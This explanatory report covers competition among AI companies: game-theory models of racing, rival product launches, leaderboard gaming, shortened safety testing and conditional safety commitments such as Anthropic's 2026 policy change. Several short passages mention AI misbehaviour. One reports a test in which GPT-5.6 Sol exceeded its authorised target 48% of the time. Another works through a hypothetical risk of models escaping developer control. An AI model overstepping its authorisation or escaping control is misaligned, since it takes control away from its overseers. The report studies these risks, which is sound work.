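The models also seem to disagree about whether openness makes a race safer, because they consider different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are, and the leader takes less care when the race is close. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* learn whether a rival has sped up, so they can respond before it builds a lead. A company could in principle prove that it was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how capable its best AI model was, though in practice a test of its speed would probably reveal something about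 that model's capability.

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would like the other to stop first, and the sooner it would learn that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by waiting. When trust is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore rule out an outcome in which both stop immediately. With enough transparency, that outcome becomes possible again.

Gan considers a much more radical kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each company's research also advances all the others equally, so each has as much reason for caution as the industry as a whole. The companies slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies would fall well short of this by publishing late or keeping some research private. The model also leaves out foreign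 rivals and criminals, who could use the published research.

### Whether AI is an arms race at all

All of these models assume that competitors might gain by going faster. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward speed. She compares AI companies and countries to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the idea of a race to justify endangering others and to dismiss agreements as hopeless.

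The forum post's threshold supports part of this argument, since above it each side would rather pause if the other did. The other side may not pause, but racing is the best response to a rival that races only if a second competitor adds little danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that it adds none. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* accepts that if the losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe, and the risk was high enough, pausing could be the better choice whatever the rival did.

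In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to American politicians describing competition with China over AI as a race. The White House's 2025 AI plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said of military AI that "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson reply that the competition has no finish line and that no lead is likely to last, because knowledge about AI spreads easily. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. By this reasoning, a country that speeds up its own AI development may also speed up its rival's.

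Without a finish line, AI may not be a race to a finish, but it could still be an arms race. Arms races between navies had no finish line either, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 even looks like the kind of reaction that defines an arms race. The argument's stronger point is that leads do not last, which reduces what a country can gain by racing.

There are exceptions, some of which Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. A few countries and companies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because those leads depended on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down.

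Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones, is a more serious exception. If each improvement made the next one come faster, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and the race would have something like a finish line after all. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility more seriously and think its early stages may already be visible in the work AI agents do for AI engineers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

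Rendall and colleagues nevertheless oppose a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the United States might lose, the race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the AI whichever country won. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to pursue such a race. If they are right, the United States could start one by acting as if it had already begun. Arbel and Tokson describe the same danger, in which each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

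Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China. How well that would work depends on which of RAND's two games the countries are playing. Evidence of American restraint could be enough to persuade China to hold back in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

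## ChatGPT and its rivals: why AI companies answer each other's releases

Since 2022, AI companies have responded to each other's releases mainly by changing things they can change quickly, such as launch dates, prices and staff assignments. Training a new AI model takes months, so one that appears a week after a rival's must have been nearly finished already. Two companies on similar schedules can therefore look as if they are reacting to each other when they are not.

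### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

By mid-2022, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots they had chosen not to release widely. Google had shown its LaMDA model in 2021 but let only small groups of the public try a limited version. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, trained its first Claude model in spring 2022. It later said it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

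In mid-November 2022, while OpenAI was preparing a more advanced model, GPT-4, its managers told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within about two weeks. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that some managers feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that Anthropic was rumoured to be about to do so. If these accounts are right, OpenAI hurried partly because of a company that was holding back its own chatbot. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed similarly overestimated the risk of a rival publishing first.

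OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", with little publicity, and a million people signed up within five days. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced one for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google.

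Both companies' demonstrations contained mistakes. An advertisement for Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's demonstration misstated figures from the accounts of Gap, a clothing company. In long conversations, Bing also produced hostile replies to some users and declarations of love to Roose. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

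Google did not open Bard to the public until 21 March. Bloomberg's Davey Alba and Julia Love reported that a senior manager had overruled staff who thought Bard could cause harm and was not ready. The manager replied that she had corrected some of their assumptions and had not made the decision alone. The report is unusually direct evidence of haste because it concerns a particular safety review rather than a general feeling of pressure.

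Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that it was now willing to because Claude was no longer as far ahead of what the public could already use. Its restraint had therefore lasted only until OpenAI released ChatGPT, as in an assurance game.

### The forecast that a later launch would slow the race

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it worried that racing between AI developers would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. Partly for this reason, it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

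OpenAI also asked forecasters with good records in prediction contests how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's, but OpenAI did not wait. It also said recent experience had shown that quiet launches have limited effect when a product gives people easy access to something new, which describes ChatGPT well.

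OpenAI called the forecasting experimental and did not publish the size of the predicted effect. It could not test the forecast, because it launched GPT-4 only once. Still, the exercise shows that OpenAI knew its timing could affect its rivals and had expert advice that delaying the launch would help. It also expected GPT-4 to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

### The replies to DeepSeek

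On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text typically about three-quarters of an English word long. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so other companies could run it themselves.

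On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost $4.40 per million output tokens. The company also gave free ChatGPT users access to a reasoning model for the first time.

OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and already planned to release it around the end of January, so the release may not have been a direct reply to R1. The free access is more likely to have been a reaction, since Altman announced it three days after R1 appeared. In China, Alibaba released a new model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people were on holiday. Reuters took the odd date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek.

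Soon after R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. A slower response came in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of two language models, the first it had released that way since 2019.

### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it immediately topped the best-known public ranking of chatbots. On 1 December, almost three years after Google's code red, Altman declared one at OpenAI in a memo to staff, which several news organisations obtained. He said OpenAI would concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health.

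OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said that the extra resources had helped but did not determine the release date, since GPT-5.2 had been in preparation for months. That is believable, because nobody can train such a model in ten days. The memo is stronger evidence than the release that OpenAI was reacting to a rival, because it changed what people there worked on. Altman later played down the memo, saying that OpenAI had also declared a code red over DeepSeek and would probably declare one once or twice a year.

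### The releases of autumn 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 topped an independent ranking on 1 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later, the same gap as between AMD's and Intel's 1 GHz chips. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and promised wider access over the following days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then released six models in two weeks of November. The table shows the most expensive of these, along with GPT-6 Astra.

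| Announced in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens of input and output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 and $50 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 and $40 |
| 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $2 and $10, rising to $4 and $20 in December |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 and $40 |
| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | $3 and $15 |

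In November, OpenAI cut the price of its best model by 20%, to exactly what Anthropic had begun charging for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. These prices come from two issues of FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter, *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) and *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). OpenAI was probably matching Anthropic, though it may have already planned the cut. Prices had not been falling steadily. GPT-6 Astra had cost two and a half times as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

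OpenAI certainly wrote its November announcement with Anthropic in mind. The company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The comparison left out nine tasks on which a backup model had replaced Fable 5.2. As FORSMILE points out, the two models cost the same per token, so the difference in cost may come from how many tokens each used or from the test conditions.

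### Why the companies keep pushing

Business customers can switch AI models much more easily than a PC maker can switch processors. A developer who pays by the token may have to change only a few lines of a program. Cognition was adding GPT-6 Astra to its coding agent, Devin, the day the model launched. Switching is harder for companies that have built their work around how one model behaves, and for people whose chatbot remembers their past conversations. But even loyal users sometimes leave. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had used ChatGPT daily for three years when he wrote, after two hours with Gemini 3, that he would not go back.

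Investors also reward companies that seem to be ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same week it began pitching to investors before its stock market listing, and it sold about $93.5 billion of shares the following week. Hashim, Irwin and Ford put the company's value at $1.3 trillion in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose the release date for the investors, but a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to want the best model at that moment.

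A company can invest in its own rival. Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that privately bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google competes with Anthropic but also makes money if Anthropic does well, which should slightly offset what Google loses if Anthropic gets ahead.

Companies compete for researchers as well as customers. In 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed many users, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to help lead a new laboratory. Windows Central reported that Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. A researcher who joins a rival brings knowledge that is hard to write down, so a company that seems to be losing can fall further behind as its staff leave.

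The companies have also promised to buy computing power on a scale that far exceeds their revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, each about 11 times the company's current annual revenue. The payments are spread over several years, but they make delays expensive. For example, if a company pays $5 billion a month for computing and expects a new model to bring in $3 billion a month, a two-month delay would lose it $6 billion of revenue, and it would still owe $10 billion for the computers. A company that rented computers only when it needed them could save some of the computing bill by slowing down.

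AI now does part of the work of building AI, which gives companies a newer reason to hurry. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Hashim and colleagues describe a report suggesting an even stronger effect at Anthropic. The prospect of recursive self-improvement makes companies more afraid of falling even slightly behind.

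A company can use its best model for its own research without selling it. This gives it a reason to develop models quickly, while customers and investors press it to release them. A company that valued its research lead highly enough might even keep its best model private so that rivals could not learn from it.

### How a company can climb a ranking

Public rankings reduce the competition between AI companies to scores that customers, investors and job applicants can understand. The most influential in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to calculate scores that predict how often one model would beat another. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

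*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models and about 2 million of these contests, and found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. First place also changed hands suspiciously fast, since no company can develop a new model in a week. Google took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November and Google again on 21 November.

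Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points either way (a standard deviation of 10), the best of 2 identical models will appear about 6 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points better. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other companies' models could fit between those scores, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

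They also simulated how much a company could gain from private testing, but reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed how much the versions varied instead of measuring it. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which would disappear as people voted on the released model. It added that any company could test privately, and that larger companies did so more because they made more models.

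Arena is right that new votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, but a company still gains an advantage by choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers this choice useful because it helps companies find their best models. The main disagreement is over whether the model that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes.

Singh and colleagues have some evidence that it may not be. When they trained a model mostly on conversations from Arena, its success rate on a test designed to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but Arena did not dispute that companies could test many versions.

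A high ranking can belong to a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta promoted the second place that its Llama 4 Maverick model had achieved on Arena, but voters there had seen an experimental version that gave longer answers with more formatting and emojis. The version Meta released came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models had almost the same score. On a separate index that combines many tests, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

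Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had labelled the version experimental and that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Arena's operators still said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A Meta executive denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

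Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score at launch to confirm that it will release exactly the model it tested. Arena also marks the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Companies may still test several versions. These changes would have stopped Meta from advertising the score of a different model from the one it released, but companies can still design models to please Arena's voters.

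### How far apart the leading companies are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it began to base 60% of the index on private questions or hidden answers, which makes it harder for companies to train for the tests. Browser makers had the same problem with the Octane speed test, which they replaced after five years. Artificial Analysis said it had to update its index early in September because models were improving so quickly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

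The table shows the best score for each of six companies. The scores for Moonshot AI and DeepSeek date from October, and the rest date from November.

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |

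Only five points separate the top three companies. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the escape-competition effect is strongest when firms are this close, because a small improvement can take a firm from third place to first. Google was much further behind in October, when its best model scored 50 and the leader's scored 58.

The order depends on the tests. In early September, Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the October version of the index, GPT-6 Astra came second and Fable 5.1 no higher than fourth, though neither model had changed. Other organisations also rank the models differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026)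 ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. With so many rankings, more than one company can advertise itself as the leader, and each trails on at least one of them.

A single score also leaves out cost, which differs widely between models. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 for only about $1 per task, based on the comparison in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Many customers would accept a score eight points lower for a twenty-fifth of the price, so companies compete on cost even when they are behind on quality.

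### Whether OpenAI tests its models for less time

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One said managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether GPT-4o was safe to release. OpenAI replied it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

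In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI described tests throughout the model's training, with "a final sweep" before the launch. It rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in three other areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company can test early versions for months and still rush the last check, which matters most for problems that arise late in training.

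Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that it had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report). Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the Financial Times that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

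The accounts of eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, also wrote that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in "a relatively short time". But the popular comparison between six months for GPT-4 and a few days in 2025 exaggerates the change, because the six months also included safety research and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

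Automation can make up for lost time in only some kinds of testing. A computer can ask a model thousands of prepared questions overnight. Automation is less useful for finding unforeseen dangers, which may take experts weeks of experiments. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The evidence that competition caused the shorter tests is weaker. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed pressure to keep up with rivals, and they were in a good position to know. But growing costs and impatient customers might also have led a company without a close rival to shorten its tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI also revised its safety rules and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

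Rivalry also gives companies a reason to advertise safety. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows people's intentions. In a test with very difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra compares with other companies' models, but promoting the model this way suggests that OpenAI expects customers to care about safety.

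### Whether releases are coming closer together

The time between major versions has become much shorter at OpenAI, but not at every company. The table shows the number of months between models with new whole version numbers, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Models | First interval | Second interval | Third interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-3 to GPT-6** | 33 months | 29 months | 13 months |
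| **Google: Gemini 1 to Gemini 4** | 12 months | 11 months | 11 months or less |
| **Anthropic: Claude 1 to Claude 4** | 4 months | 8 months | 15 months |

Google's intervals barely changed, and Anthropic's grew longer until Claude 4 in May 2025. But companies choose their own version numbers, and a whole number does not represent a fixed amount of progress.

Smaller upgrades now come much faster. In 2023, OpenAI took almost eight months to follow GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo. In 2025, GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. In 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took about 70 days to replace Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

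When browser makers shortened their release cycles, each version contained fewer changes. AI upgrades have not necessarily become smaller, since GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on Artificial Analysis' index in those 75 days. Companies can achieve this by training an existing model further, which takes less time than starting again.

Releases would probably have sped up somewhat even without rivalry, because the companies have far more computing power than in 2023 and AI helps with their research. The release dates alone aren't enough to separate these causes, but they do show that a company now has less time to learn from one model's use before it releases the next. If a problem takes two months to discover, as some of GPT-4's did, a company that releases an upgrade every ten weeks has about two weeks to fix it before the next release.

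## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Several AI companies have promised in writing to take precautions before they build or release dangerous models, and some of these promises depend on how careful their rivals are. Anthropic made one of the strictest promises, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but withdrew it in February 2026. It has since restricted access to some of its most capable models without visibly losing its lead, though this is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

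### The terms of four promises

OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in its 2018 charter. It worried that late-stage work on AGI would become a race with too little time for precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

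The promise was a sensible answer to a race with a finish line. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a leader can take every safety precaution if the second team does not mind who wins. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared the right values. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one source of the company's good incentives. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

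Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment also covered releases.

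Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its default rule, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, is not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the four conditions that OpenAI set itself:

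- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced AI a "collective-action problem", because one company's protection against theft is worth much less to society if other companies lack it. The same year, it warned that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is the vaguest of the four, since Google DeepMind did not say how many developers would have to fall short or what it would do then. In *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* (April 2026), the company again argued that some precautions lose much of their social value unless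 developers apply them widely.

### Realism or a route to the lowest standard

The case for a conditional promise is strongest when the danger comes from misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only half. Criminals will use the rival's model. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then protect the public much less, but they still block some harmless questions from scientists, who may also go to the rival.

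The case is much weaker when each model is dangerous on its own, for instance because it might escape its developer's control. Suppose OpenAI's model has a 1% chance of escaping and the rival's has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one escapes is about 11%. If OpenAI relaxed its precautions until its own risk was 8%, it would still be more careful than the rival, but the combined risk would rise to about 17%. OpenAI's third condition should rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

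Conditional promises can also let the least careful company set everyone's standard. If three companies each block 95% of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocks 50%, a promise only to do better than the newcomer would let all three drop to 51%. If the newcomer then fell to 30%, they could lower their rates again. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a related cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

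However, a company that expects its rivals to respond has less to gain from being careless. If each company relaxes its safeguards only after another does, none will relax them first, and high standards can last, as in an assurance game. This works only if companies can observe each other's safeguards and if a company tempted to relax its own cares whether rivals follow. A newcomer with few customers may not care how OpenAI responds.

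### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old version committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

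The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all companies and what it commits to itself is clearest for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including groups backed by powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and publish reports on the results. It doesn't promise to stop if it cannot make the argument, except in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

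Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

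Anthropic's central argument for withdrawing the promise was that if careful companies paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced its third safety level alone in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise because of pressure it expected, before it had found out how much a pause would set it back.

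A pause by one company might be useful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival would overtake the company that paused. But in Gan's model, a drastic slowdown by one company still makes a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a rule for all companies would.

The original policy did influence other companies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies that had published one. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents. This is some of the best evidence for a race to the top in AI, though mainly for a race to publish policies, which is much easier than delaying a model to comply with one.

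The 2026 policy also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it uses rivals' risks to help justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its precautions compare with theirs. When that argument is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse without disclosing it, but they do not prevent the company from going ahead.

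### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to the February policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research enough to fit at least two years of progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will** | To delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
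| **There is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk** | To match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying as needed |
| **One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second and third promises could raise standards, unlike OpenAI's 2025 clause, which only allows a company to lower them. But none of the three requires a delay when the leading companies are close and at least one of them is careless. That is the most worrying case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it may well be the most likely, since the leading companies' best models were close in November 2026.

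Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' unreleased models and private safety work. It acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies, and they might help if the companies let them share enough of what they learn.

Anthropic's policy can also change quickly. The company issued three more versions between April and the end of May 2026, the first of which still had the appendix on competitors.

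### Defenders and critics of the change

Anthropic's defenders saw the old promise as too rigid. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member objected to the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports both remarks. The second refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A company that expects competition to tempt it has the same reason to make a promise that is hard to break.

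In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. He asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. This matters most in an assurance game, where each side will hold back only if it expects the others to do the same.

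Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the original policy had received too much praise. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

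Other companies also relaxed their rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This looks like a race to the bottom, though greater demand from armed forces could have produced the same result without any company reacting to another. Other results in the index were mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it broadened its tests and worked with more outside testers.

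### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of academics, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

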